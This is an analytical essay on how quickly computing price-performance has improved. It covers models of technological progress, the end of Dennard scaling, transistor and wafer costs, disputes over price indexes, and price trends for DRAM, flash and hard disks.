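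BloombergNEF's Evelina Stoikou sees the increase in battery prices as a sign of a maturing industry. She told Kothari (2026), in an interview for *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, that prices drop very steeply in young industries and that she expects battery prices to keep falling. BloombergNEF expects the declines to be more gradual than before. If she is right about young industries, a rate measured over an industry's early decades will be too optimistic for its later ones.

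### The argument about cars

Naik's post quoted Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who had told CNET that he drove a 1964 car and a 2010 one and that "there's not that much difference" in top speed or miles per gallon. Dally said computing would start to look like the car industry if Moore's law ended.

One of Naik's readers didn't believe him. The reader had compared two popular mid-range Fords, a 1970 Maverick and a 2012 Focus, and found that the Focus had about twice the engine power and 1.5 to 2 times the gas mileage. The Focus was also roomier, far safer and more reliable, but it cost about twice as much after adjusting for inflation.

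By the reader's figures, cars doubled in both power and price over 42 years, so power per dollar did not improve. A more generous measure, power multiplied by mileage, improved 3 to 4 times, which is a doubling every 21 to 26 years. Dividing by the price leaves an improvement of 1.5 to 2 times, or a doubling every 42 to 72 years, much slower than anything in Naik's slowdown scenario.

Reliability supports the reader's argument better. Another comment cited a Consumer Reports survey in which five-year-old cars had about a third fewer problems than five-year-old cars in 2005. If that improvement took five years, trouble-free driving doubles about every 8.5 years, which is faster than Naik's range. A car that lasts longer is also cheaper per year of use, so the higher price matters less.

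Dally and the reader were therefore both right about what they measured. Engine power per dollar grew about 200-fold between 1896 and 1971, at the rate in the table. After that, carmakers and regulators put much of their effort into safety, emissions and comfort, which power per dollar doesn't measure. Something similar could happen to computers if laptops are already fast enough and their makers start to compete on battery life or weight.

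### Why chips improved faster than engines

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, explain the differences with a simple formula:

*k* = *A* × *K* / *d*

*K* is the growth rate of the world's pool of useful engineering ideas, which every technology draws on. In the simulation, inventors combine existing ideas in pairs, and successful combinations join the pool. If each idea is used in one pair per step and a quarter of the pairs succeed, the pool grows by 12.5 percent a step, because there are half as many pairs as ideas. The pool grows by the same percentage each step, which is why progress is exponential.

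*A* measures how strongly performance depends on a dimension that engineers can change. Chips have a high *A* because smaller transistors switch faster and more of them fit on the same silicon. Some other technologies improve with size instead. For example, doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts its cost by about 40 percent, but its size can be doubled only a limited number of times.

*d* is the number of parts that a typical design change affects, including the part being changed. For example, the made-up values *K* = 12 percent, *A* = 3 and *d* = 1 give an improvement of 36 percent a year, about the rate for processors. With *A* = 1 and *d* = 3 instead, the improvement is 4 percent a year, which is closer to the rate for electric motors.

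The term for complexity comes from McNerney (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. In that model, an engineer who changes one part must also change the parts connected to it, and keeps the new design only if the whole group becomes cheaper. As costs fall, a random redesign of several parts is less and less likely to beat the current one. If *C* is the cost and *m* the number of attempts, then:

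d*C*/d*m* = −*B* × *C*^(*d*+1)

where *B* is a constant. Solving this shows that, after many attempts, cost is proportional to *m*^(−1/*d*). To halve the cost, engineers need 2^*d* times as many attempts in total: twice as many if each part is independent, but 32 times as many if each change affects five parts.

Basnet and Magee draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney to explain why engines have a high *d*. A machine that carries power works efficiently only if each part's electrical or mechanical resistance matches the next part's, so changing one part means changing the other. Chip designers only need to pass on a signal, so they deliberately mismatch the parts to keep them from affecting each other much. Machines that handle a lot of power also have more trouble with side effects such as heat.

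There is some evidence that technologies improve more slowly when their parts interfere with each other. In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) searched the patents of 27 technologies for six words that tend to appear when one part causes trouble for another. Technologies with fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation of 0.56 explains about a third of the variation, which is decent for such a crude method. Words like "problem" also appear in patents for other reasons, as in one about screening luggage.

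If the theory is right, chips improved quickly because shrinking transistors helped so much and because a chip's parts barely interfered with each other. Once transistors stop shrinking, or heat in one part of a chip limits what another part can do, *A* falls or *d* rises, and chips improve more slowly, as other machines do.

### Wright's law

Another explanation is practice. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, found in 1936 that the cost of building a given airplane fell as the factory made more of them:

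*C* = *C*₀ × *P*^(−*w*)

*P* is the total number built so far, and *w* is a constant that measures how quickly the factory improves as it builds more. The rule, now called Wright's law, also works for many other products. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that it fits Ford's Model T quite well.

Bell's upper estimate for computers, a cost cut of 15 percent with each doubling of total output, corresponds to *w* = 0.23. At that rate, halving the cost takes 4.3 doublings, which means total output must grow about 19-fold. If total output doubles every two years, price-performance doubles every 8.5 years. To double it in under five years through learning alone, manufacturers would have to double their total output every 14 months, which is hard to keep up for long.

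Wright's law and a steady exponential give the same forecast when total output grows exponentially. If total output *P* grows as e^(*gt*), then cost *C* falls as e^(−*wgt*), a constant rate of *wg* a year. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that output grew roughly exponentially for almost all of their 62 technologies.

That makes it hard to tell which law is right. Nagy's team tested them by making forecasts from each past year, using only the earlier data, and comparing these with what happened. Wright's law did best, but only slightly better than an exponential. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found much the same, and when one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too.

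Wright's law and the exponential give different forecasts once sales stop growing. A factory that makes the same number of chips every year doubles its 10-year total in the 20th year, and doesn't double it again until the 40th. Wright's law therefore predicts slower and slower progress, while the exponential predicts the same rate as before. If Wright's law holds, Naik was right to worry about demand. Wartime production is a better test of the two than most because output changed so abruptly. Singh and colleagues cite a study of military products in the Second World War, in which growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to lower costs.

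### If computing slowed to ordinary rates

Chance variation alone would not explain a slowdown to the rates in Naik's range. Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which it changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. For transistors, they estimate an average fall of 0.50 a year in log cost and a typical shock of 0.24. Over 10 years, that implies about 150 times as many transistors per dollar, with a 95 percent range of very roughly 27 to 820 times. Under this model, the chance of a gain of 2 times or less is negligible.

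But by Mack's figures, the gain in the decade before 2015 was only about sevenfold, already far outside that range, so the old trend had broken. That trend was also fairly recent. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) looked at six measures of computing, storage and data transmission, five of them going back to the 19th century, and found that doubling times had become shorter in all six, which means the rate had changed before and can change again.

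How far the rate of progress would fall is less clear. After the break, the doubling time was still only 3.6 years, and the data on other industries make a long-run doubling time of 5 to 10 years at least as plausible as Naik's 10 to 25. The table shows what each rate would mean for someone who buys computers, under some simple assumptions.

| Price-performance doubles every | Best age to replace a machine | Annual budget after 10 years | Value of a two-year lead |
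|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.8 years | unchanged | 100% |
| 5 years | 6.5 years | 8 times | 32% |
| 10 years | 9.6 years | 16 times | 15% |
| 25 years | 16 years | 24 times | 6% |

The second column assumes that a machine costs four times as much to buy as to run for a year, that new machines get cheaper to buy and to run at the same rate, and that old ones never break. If *r* is the yearly rate of improvement, *p* the purchase price, *c* the yearly running cost and *L* the age at replacement, the total cost of doing a fixed amount of work forever is (*p* + *cL*) / (1 − e^(−*rL*)). It is lowest when:

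e^(*rL*) − 1 − *rL* = *rp* / *c*

Owners would therefore keep their machines longer. If the doubling time rose fivefold, from 2 years to 10, the best lifetime for a machine would be only 2.5 times as long. In practice, wear and the end of software updates would force some replacements earlier.

The third column is for a company that wants its annual computing purchases to grow 32-fold over a decade. If price-performance doubles every two years, the company can do this on the same budget. If it doubles every 10 years, the company has to spend 16 times as much, mostly on more machines, and must also find the space and electricity for them. That means raising spending by 32 percent a year, which few customers can do for long. The actual increase might be smaller, because such large orders would lower prices somewhat through Wright's law.

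If the doubling time rose from 2 years to 10, customers would keep chips longer, and chipmakers' replacement sales would fall by about 60 percent unless customers expanded their fleets. The leading company would also find it harder to charge extra. When price-performance doubles every two years, a chip two years ahead of a rival's does twice as much per dollar of manufacturing cost, so its maker can charge up to twice as much. With a 10-year doubling time, a company with the same lead could charge only up to 15 percent more. Chips would then become a commodity, as in McKinsey's scenario, although a company whose customers depend on its software could keep charging extra for longer.

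Thinner margins would help buyers but make technical progress harder to measure. Suppose a chip costs $1,000 to make and sells for $2,000. If competition pushes the price down close to $1,000, price-performance nearly doubles without any technical progress. At a 10-year doubling time, that price cut would raise price-performance as much as almost a decade of improvement in chips, so someone who looked only at prices could miss the start of a slowdown.

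## Conventional processors since 2005

When people say that computers have stopped getting faster, they usually mean the general-purpose processor, or CPU. One can measure a CPU's price-performance by dividing its score on a standard benchmark, a fixed set of test programs, by its inflation-adjusted price. On that measure, CPUs improved very quickly until about 2005, less quickly until about 2015, and slowly since. Progress slowed because smaller transistors stopped being much faster around 2005 and, some years later, more or less stopped being cheaper.

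### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink all of a transistor's dimensions, and its voltage, by the same factor. The power a transistor uses to switch is roughly:

power = *C* × *V*² × *f*

*C* is the capacitance, meaning the charge the transistor needs per volt, *V* is the supply voltage, and *f* is the clock frequency. In a typical generation, engineers shrank a transistor's dimensions to 0.7 times their previous size. Capacitance and voltage fell by the same factor, and the frequency could rise by a factor of 1.4 because smaller transistors switch sooner. Together, these changes reduced the power per transistor to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half its previous value.

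Each transistor's area also halved, so a chip of the same size held twice as many. It ran 1.4 times as fast and used no more power than before. The economist Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, calls this "faster thrown in for free".

Leakage current ended the steady reduction in processors' supply voltage. A transistor never switches off completely, and the current that still flows depends on its threshold, the voltage at which it turns on. Engineers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold, or the transistor becomes slow. But at room temperature, each reduction of 70 to 100 millivolts in the threshold raises the leakage about tenfold. For decades the leakage was too small to matter. By the early 2000s it accounted for a large part of a processor's power, and the supply voltage stopped falling at around one volt.

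With *V* fixed, the same formula gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, so a smaller transistor uses about as much power as the old one, and twice as many transistors in the same area produce about twice the heat. If the clock speed also stays fixed, each generation still produces 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 times the heat of the last.

Clock speeds stalled around 2004. According to Flamm, Intel's fastest processors stayed at 4 gigahertz until shortly before 2020. IBM reached 5.5 gigahertz in 2012 in a mainframe with advanced cooling, but its next processors ran slower.

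### Several cores instead of one fast one

Each generation still gave manufacturers more transistors, which they used to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. A core that runs at 80 percent of the speed needs only about 80 percent of the voltage, which by the power formula cuts its power to 0.8³, or 51 percent. Two such cores use about as much power as one full-speed core and do 1.6 times the work.

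AMD sold a dual-core desktop chip in 2005, and Intel followed with its Core 2 Duo in 2006. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, compared Intel desktop chips with published benchmark scores. Those introduced in 2000–2004 had one core and an average clock speed of 2.4 gigahertz. Those introduced in 2010–2013 averaged three cores but only 3.0 gigahertz.

The catch is that two cores do 1.6 times the work only if there is work for both. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a fraction *p* of a program can run in parallel on *n* cores, then:

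speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

A program that is 90 percent parallel runs 3.1 times as fast on 4 cores as on one, and 6.4 times as fast on 16. No number of cores will make it more than 10 times as fast, because the remaining tenth runs one step at a time.

The effect is easy to see in the benchmarks of the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation whose tests come in two forms. One times a single task, and the other runs many copies at once to measure throughput. Flamm fitted growth rates to the scores of Intel desktop processors on programs that mostly use whole numbers:

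| Period | Single task, growth per year | Throughput, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% | 62% |
| 2000–2004 | 33% | 47% |
| 2005–2016 | 17% | 25% |

At 58 percent a year, performance doubles every 18 months. At 17 percent it takes 4.4 years.

Heat eventually limited the extra cores too. Researchers had projected that by 2018 up to half of a chip's cores would have to stay off at any one time to keep it from overheating, a problem they called dark silicon. Flamm notes that PC users were already seeing a mild form of this when their processors slowed down or idled some cores during heavy computation.

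### What a transistor costs

Even without faster clocks, computing keeps getting cheaper if transistors do. Manufacturers process chips on round wafers of silicon, so the cost of a transistor is:

cost per transistor = wafer price / (usable area × transistors per unit of area × yield)

If a new process node doubles the density while the wafer price and the yield (the share of chips that work) stay the same, a transistor costs half as much. Flamm points out that this means a fall of 21 percent a year with a new node every three years, and almost 30 percent with one every two years, the industry's pace from the mid-1990s.

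Wafers became more expensive to process at each node, but the industry occasionally moved to larger wafers, which brought the cost per unit of area back down. It last did this around 2002, when it went from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre wafers. Intel expected 450-millimetre wafers at the 22-nanometre node, but the industry never adopted them. Without another increase in wafer size, rising processing costs reduced the gains from density after 2002.

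Fixed costs grew even faster. To print a chip design, a factory needs a set of masks, which work like stencils. Flamm cites estimates of $450,000 to $700,000 for a set at 130 nanometres and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometres. For a product that needs 5,000 wafers, the masks add about $90 to $140 per wafer at the older node and $2,000 to $3,600 at the newer one. The cost of designing an advanced chip rose from under $30 million in 2004 to about $270 million in 2014. Companies with small orders often save money by staying on an older node, where each transistor costs more to print but the masks and design work are cheap.

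### Was 28 nanometres the last node to make transistors cheaper?

Naik's readers had argued over the claim that Moore's law ended at 28 nanometres. The best-known version of that claim, in Or-Bach's *28 nm* (2014), used Moore's original definition, which was based on cost. Or-Bach wrote that manufacturers could keep making transistors smaller but not cheaper. The most interesting of the argument's three parts was that some components of a typical chip, such as its built-in memory and analogue circuits, barely shrink. A company that moved a whole chip to a newer node would pay the higher wafer price for all of it but get the extra density on only some of it, so Or-Bach expected most such chips to cost more. Or-Bach ran MonolithIC 3D, which works on stacking circuits in layers, and had a commercial interest in the end of ordinary shrinking.

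Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom design chips and pay other companies, called foundries, to make them. According to Flamm, all four also complained publicly that their costs per transistor had stopped falling as they used to. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre node and kept their graphics processors on 28 nanometres for five years. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had gone up at 14 nanometres.

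The strongest evidence came nine years after the original claim, from Google, which buys many chips and doesn't sell a competing way to make them. Or-Bach reported that Google's Milind Shah told a 2023 engineering conference that the cost of a transistor had stalled at 28 nanometres and stayed flat in every generation since. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes Shah's figures as showing a slight increase since 2012.

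However, many of the early charts were weaker evidence than they seemed. Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM said in a conference keynote that all the graphs showing rising costs came from a single consultancy report, which was based on a model. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, covered the talk on its blog and added that foundries publish very little about their costs.

Intel disputed the claim. In 2015 it told investors that processing a given area of silicon cost 29 percent more at 14 nanometres than at 22, but that transistors had shrunk so much that each one cost 38 percent less. Flamm compared Intel's numbers with a chart the company had presented in 2012 and found them inconsistent, because Intel had changed its figures for earlier years. In the 2012 version, transistor costs fell about 30 percent a year in the early 2000s, and the decline then slowed to 18 percent. In the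 2015 version, they had fallen by only 12 to 18 percent a year all along, which made the latest node look like an acceleration. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from counting transistors on real chips to using a theoretical measure of density. Intel's next node arrived about two years late, and the delay alone reduced the projected fall in transistor costs from 21 percent a year to under 10.

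Wafer prices allow a rough check. TSMC, the largest foundry, doesn't publish its prices, but HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* lists estimates. Nvidia publishes the transistor count and area of its largest chips, which TSMC made on the same nodes. These are graphics and AI processors rather than CPUs, but they come from the same factories. The last column is the wafer price divided by the number of transistors that would fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, ignoring defects and the wasted edge.

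| Node | Wafer price | Nvidia chip | Transistors per mm² | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $3,000 (2014) | GM200: 8 billion on 601 mm² | 13 million | $3.19 |
| 7 nm | $10,000 (2018) | GA100: 54 billion on 826 mm² | 66 million | $2.16 |
| 5 nm | $16,000 (2020) | GH100: 80 billion on 814 mm² | 98 million | $2.30 |

The cost per transistor fell by about a third between the 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre generations, then rose slightly. The net fall from 2014 to 2020 was 28 percent. At that rate, transistors per dollar would double every 13 years, or roughly every 10 after inflation. Before 2015, according to Mack's figures, doubling took 3.6 years.

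A separate estimate gives a similar result for the last step. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, modelled wafer prices from TSMC's financial reports, a method that Jones (2020) examined in detail in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000* gives $9,346 for a 7-nanometre wafer and $16,988 for a 5-nanometre one, an increase of 82 percent. A large graphics chip costs $233 on the older node and $238 on the newer. Dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives 40 such chips per wafer at 7 nanometres and 71 at 5, an increase of 78 percent. The higher wafer price therefore almost exactly offsets the extra density, leaving no saving for the customer.

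Whether the newest step, from 3 to 2 nanometres, lowered the cost per transistor depends on which wafer prices are correct. Design & Reuse puts a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000 and a 2-nanometre one at $30,000 or more. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites supply-chain sources who say that 3-nanometre wafers already sell for $25,000 to $27,000, which makes $30,000 an increase of only 10 to 20 percent. The website Live in the Future (2026) puts the gain in transistor density at 15 to 23 percent. With that gain, a transistor costs 22 to 30 percent more at 2 nanometres using Design & Reuse's prices, while TrendForce's figures give a change between an 11 percent fall and a 4 percent rise.

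Or-Bach's claim was strictly wrong, at least for companies that order enough chips to spread out the cost of masks and design, but costs did stop falling quickly at about the node Or-Bach named. The claim may have been right for smaller customers. On-chip memory, which Or-Bach had singled out in 2014, stopped shrinking at the 5-nanometre node.

### Higher costs or higher margins?

A wafer's price includes the foundry's profit, so it can rise even when nothing has become harder to make. TSMC is in a strong position to raise prices. After GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7-nanometre process in 2018, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still developing the most advanced nodes for processors, and demand for AI chips has since outgrown supply. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes a Broadcom executive who said that TSMC was reaching its capacity limits and that this had become a bottleneck,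 even though TSMC would keep adding capacity into 2027.

Manufacturing costs rose a lot. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes a plan for TSMC to spend $40 billion in Arizona on capacity for 50,000 wafers a month at 5 and 3 nanometres. If the factories ran full for five years, they would make three million wafers, and the investment would come to about $13,000 per wafer, not including silicon, chemicals, electricity or wages. No foundry could sell such wafers for the $3,000 that a 28-nanometre wafer cost in 2014.

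But once a foundry has paid for a factory, its wafers become much cheaper to make, and competition used to make foundries pass some of the savings on to customers. That isn't happening now. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* puts a 2-nanometre wafer above $30,000, roughly twice the price of a 5-nanometre one, which implies about $15,000 for 5 nanometres, hardly less than in 2020. TrendForce also reported that TSMC was raising prices on existing nodes for 2026 by single-digit percentages, while Design & Reuse put the rise at 5 to 10 percent. Higher costs for labour, energy or new factories abroad might explain part of this, but scarcity seems the likelier reason for most of it, given that Live in the Future reports record profits for TSMC in 2026.

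The distinction matters for forecasts, although a buyer in 2026 pays the same price either way. New capacity or stronger competition from Intel or Samsung could remove a scarcity premium within a few years, but a 2-nanometre factory would still be expensive to build.

### Why the price indexes disagree

The US government's producer price index for microprocessors fell by about 50 percent a year in the late 1990s but by only 3 percent a year between 2011 and early 2015. This suggests that progress slowed sharply, though economists still disagree about whether it did.

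Byrne, Oliner and Sichel think the index went wrong because Intel changed how it set its prices. The index probably uses the matched-model method, which tracks the price of each chip model over time and averages the changes. That worked while Intel kept cutting the price of old chips to make room for new ones. Intel cut the price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release, but did so for only about 20 percent of those introduced in 2010–2012. Suppose a chip stays at $300, and a year later Intel brings out one that is twice as fast for the same price. A dollar now buys twice as much computing, but a matched-model index stays the same because no individual model has changed in price.

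Byrne and colleagues used a hedonic index instead, which estimates from many chips how much buyers pay for quality, and then asks how the price of a given quality changes. They took Intel's list prices for each chip's first four quarters on sale and fitted this equation to each pair of neighbouring years:

ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(SPEC score) + *d* × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)

The coefficient *d* is the change in the logarithm of price at constant performance. The table compares their results with the official index and with their alternative version, which uses technical features such as clock speed and the number of cores instead of the SPEC score.

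| Average change per year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic, SPEC score | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, technical features | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |

The first row implies that there was no slowdown before 2013, which Flamm disputes. Flamm built an index from Intel's list prices that accounts for more features, comparing 162 pairs of successive price lists. The index fell 50 percent a year in 2001–2004 but only 3.5 percent a year between late 2010 and mid-2014. Flamm argues that using a single benchmark score distorts the result because it leaves out features that affect what a chip costs to make. Flamm simulated a market in which the true price cut was $10, and a regression that used only speed estimated it at $75. Flamm also objects to relying on early prices, because Intel sells most of a model's volume after the first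 year.

Byrne and his co-authors reply that an index based on technical features implies almost no improvement in chips after 2010, when SPEC scores were still rising. They seem right, and Flamm's index has a related weakness because its regression gives each family of chip designs its own constant. When a new family offers more speed at the old price, that constant absorbs the improvement and the index barely moves. This would explain why Flamm's index falls at nearly the same rate as a simpler matched-model one, 3.5 percent a year against 2.3.

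The SPEC-based index has problems in the other direction. The 2010 and 2011 pair accounts for much of the 42 percent in the last period, and without it the average is about 32 percent. More importantly, *b* is around 2.6 in most of the later years, so a chip that is twice as fast sells for about six times as much, and the index counts this as a sixfold gain in quality. That may fairly describe what buyers will pay for, but Naik asked how much computing a dollar buys, and an index that answers this should count twice the speed as twice the computing.

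The simplest calculation avoids both problems. Byrne and colleagues found that throughput scores rose 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. If the price of a typical new chip had stayed the same, throughput per dollar would have doubled every 2.7 years. Prices of new chips actually fell somewhat, so it doubled a little faster than that. Progress was slower than in the 1990s, but much faster than the standstill shown in the official index.

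### Performance per dollar since 2000

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, made this direct comparison for a longer period. They collected SPEC scores from three versions of the benchmark, linked the versions using machines tested on more than one, and matched each score to the processor's inflation-adjusted price at release. They fitted a trend that could change slope in 2005 and 2015. They give their results as percentages, but the underlying numbers are base-10 logarithms, so a listed decline of 5.1 means that the cost fell by about 11 percent a year. The table shows the results as doubling times.

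| Measure | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput, whole numbers | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Throughput, floating point | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| Single task, whole numbers | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| Single task, floating point | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | cost rose |

The figures for 2005–2015 closely match the simple calculation from Byrne's data. The estimates in the last column are less certain. For whole-number throughput, the 95 percent interval runs from 4.8 to 7.6 years, and for single tasks the improvement is too small to distinguish from none. That period also ends during the post-pandemic chip shortage, though Coyle and Hampton note that the slowdown began before it. Companies mostly use SPEC to compare servers, so the results describe servers and workstations better than cheap laptops.

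People who rented computers faced the slowdown too. Coyle and Hampton also tracked Amazon's British prices for two popular sizes of cloud server, adjusted for performance. Prices fell steeply around 2013 and 2014, when Microsoft entered the market, and have fallen more slowly since.

Grace (2017) had noticed the change earlier, in work for the research group AI Impacts that compared prices with the theoretical speed of graphics processors and with scores on a popular PC benchmark. Computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every 4 years (a doubling time of 1.2 years), but on these measures it now took about 12 years (a doubling time of 3.6 years). Grace called the data "a real mess" and thought the use of different measures might explain some of the gap between the two rates, but probably not all.

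The most pessimistic figures for desktops come from *Trends in Computing* (Blok 2011), a page that Rik Blok updated until January 2021 with prices from advertisements in local Canadian shops. By then, speed per dollar spent on a processor and motherboard together was flat, with a fitted doubling time of 130 years and an error margin three times as large. Blok's method exaggerates the slowdown because it gives most weight to the last 18 months, which included the start of the pandemic, and treats every Core i7 as equally fast at a given clock speed, although Intel kept improving the design.

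How often owners replace their PCs suggests a rate in between. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five to six years, up from four. By the replacement formula given earlier, with the same costs, a four-year cycle makes sense if price-performance doubles about every 2.2 years, and a cycle of five to six years makes sense if it doubles every 3.2 to 4.4 years. People don't replace PCs by formula, but the result is close to the other estimates for that time.

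### More researchers for the same progress

The industry had to work harder and harder even while Moore's law held. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat progress as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as the growth rate, about 35 percent a year in continuous terms. It measures effort as the total research spending of chip companies and their suppliers divided by the wages of skilled workers, which gives a rough number of researchers. From the early 1970s to 2014, the growth rate stayed about the same while effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by effort, therefore fell 18-fold, or nearly 7 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

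Some of that spending went on products and features unrelated to smaller transistors, so the true fall may be smaller. If the estimate is right and the industry had stopped adding researchers in 2014, the growth rate would have halved in a decade, even without a hard physical limit. The doubling time for transistors would have gone from two years to four, and would reach eight after another decade.

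This supports Naik's view that progress depends on demand, since only growing sales can pay for growing research. Singh and colleagues found that patent counts hardly predict which fields improve fastest, but this is compatible with Naik's view, because effort within a field may still have to keep growing just to maintain its rate of improvement. AI has brought the chip industry a great deal of new money since 2022, and more of the industry's research now goes into specialised AI chips, which have kept improving faster than CPUs.

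### The doubling time for processors

The best estimate of the doubling time since 2015 is six to seven years for work that can use all of a processor's cores. This falls between Naik's slowdown and fast-doubling scenarios, though the uncertainty range extends just into fast doubling. For a single task that can't be split up, the estimate is 12 years or more, which fits the slowdown scenario.

If the pace of 2015–2022 continued, by mid-2026 a dollar bought 3.4 to 4.4 times as much throughput as when Naik wrote twelve years earlier, and about twice as much single-task speed. The fast-doubling scenario required improvement by a factor of more than 5.3 over that period, and the slowdown scenario allowed at most 2.3.

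At the same pace, a dollar would buy four to six times as much throughput in 2041 as in 2026. That is probably optimistic, because between 2015 and 2022 processors still benefited from the move to 7 nanometres, the last step in the wafer-price comparison that clearly made transistors cheaper. Without another such step, keeping that pace would require designers to get more work out of each transistor or a foundry to cut its prices. A doubling time of 10 years, the fast end of the slowdown scenario, would give 2.8 times as much throughput per dollar over the same 15 years.

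## Memory and storage

The amount of memory a dollar buys grew very quickly for decades, grew more slowly after about 2010, and began to fall in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, a dollar bought less than a quarter as much working memory as it had a year earlier.

### How each technology gets cheaper

A computer keeps the data it is using in dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. Manufacturers made DRAM cheaper by shrinking the cells to fit more on each wafer. In *Memory Mania*, Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) of SemiAnalysis estimate that DRAM density grew about 100-fold a decade when progress was fastest, but only about twofold over the past decade.

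The capacitor is a large part of the problem. It must hold enough charge for a sensor at the end of a long wire to detect whether the cell is full or empty, and the charge depends on the capacitor's surface area. If the capacitor is an upright cylinder, that area is about π × width × height. To double the density, engineers must cut the width to 0.7 times its old value and make the cylinder 1.4 times as tall to keep the same area, which doubles the ratio of height to width. That ratio is already close to 100 to 1, and each cell holds only tens of thousands of electrons, so small variations in manufacturing or temperature can cause errors.

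*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes the same slowdown in the capacity of a single chip. Capacity used to quadruple every 3 to 6 years, but quadrupling from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than 10 years.

Flash memory, which phones and solid-state drives use, keeps its data without power. It stores charge inside the transistor itself, so it needs no capacitor. Manufacturers now build flash cells in stacked layers and store several bits in each cell. Extra layers save less and less money, however. Suppose a wafer costs *F* to process regardless of the number of layers, plus *c* for each of its *n* layers. Then:

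cost per bit ∝ *F*/*n* + *c*

If *F* equals the cost of 100 layers, for example, going from 100 layers to 200 cuts the cost per bit by 25 percent. Going from 200 to 1,000, the highest layer count in the projections StorageNewsletter cites, cuts it by only another 27 percent. To do better, manufacturers have to make each layer cheaper, pack the cells within it more closely or store more bits per cell.

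A hard disk stores bits as magnetised spots on spinning platters. A platter costs about the same to make however many bits it holds, so disks get cheaper per byte mainly when engineers pack the spots more closely.

### Prices per gigabyte

The longest price series is for DRAM. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* uses two datasets, one compiled by the retired computer scientist John McCallum and one from the market research firm Objective Analysis. The two agree closely, though they may share some sources. For flash and disks, *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) divides the industry's revenue by the bits it shipped. Lauhoff and Shahidi work at IBM, which sells tape storage, but their method is simple and treats flash and disks alike. Their prices aren't adjusted for inflation, so the table subtracts about 2.6 percent a year. The early disk figures are unadjusted.

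| Technology | Period | Fall in price per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM (McCallum) | 1957–2018 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| DRAM (McCallum) | 2010–2018 | 15% | 4.3 years |
| DRAM (Objective Analysis) | 1991–2019 | 33% | 1.7 years |
| DRAM (Objective Analysis) | 2010–2019 | 12% | 5.5 years |
| Hard disks | about 1980–2010 | 30–40% | 1.4–1.9 years |
| Hard disks | 2012–2025 | 15% | 4.2 years |
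| Flash | 2012–2025 | 19% | 3.3 years |

Progress in DRAM and disks slowed around 2010. Flash held up better, with density still growing about 30 percent a year. Before the shortage, flash and disks were within Naik's fast-doubling scenario, and DRAM was on its edge.

DRAM prices swing so much that trends over short periods are misleading. Ma and Patterson found that the price per gigabyte of DDR4, an older standard type of DRAM, fell by 46 percent between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, the amount of memory a dollar buys doubles every 3.4 years, but the period includes a glut in 2023, when manufacturers and their customers had far more memory than they could use.

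Flash prices fell more slowly than density rose. If a wafer had cost the same every year, density growth of 31 percent would have cut the price per bit by 24 percent a year. Lauhoff and Shahidi's unadjusted figure is an annual fall of 17 percent. The difference implies that the price of a given area of flash rose almost 9 percent a year, as one would expect if each new layer adds to the cost. This estimate is rough because their density figure is for the best product on sale and their price is an average over all products.

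### What happened to Kryder's law

Naik thought Kryder's law, the hard-disk equivalent of Moore's law, might also end soon. The name comes from Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* (2005) and refers to Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk manufacturer Seagate. Disk density had grown from about 100 million to 110 billion bits per square inch in 15 years, doubling every 18 months.

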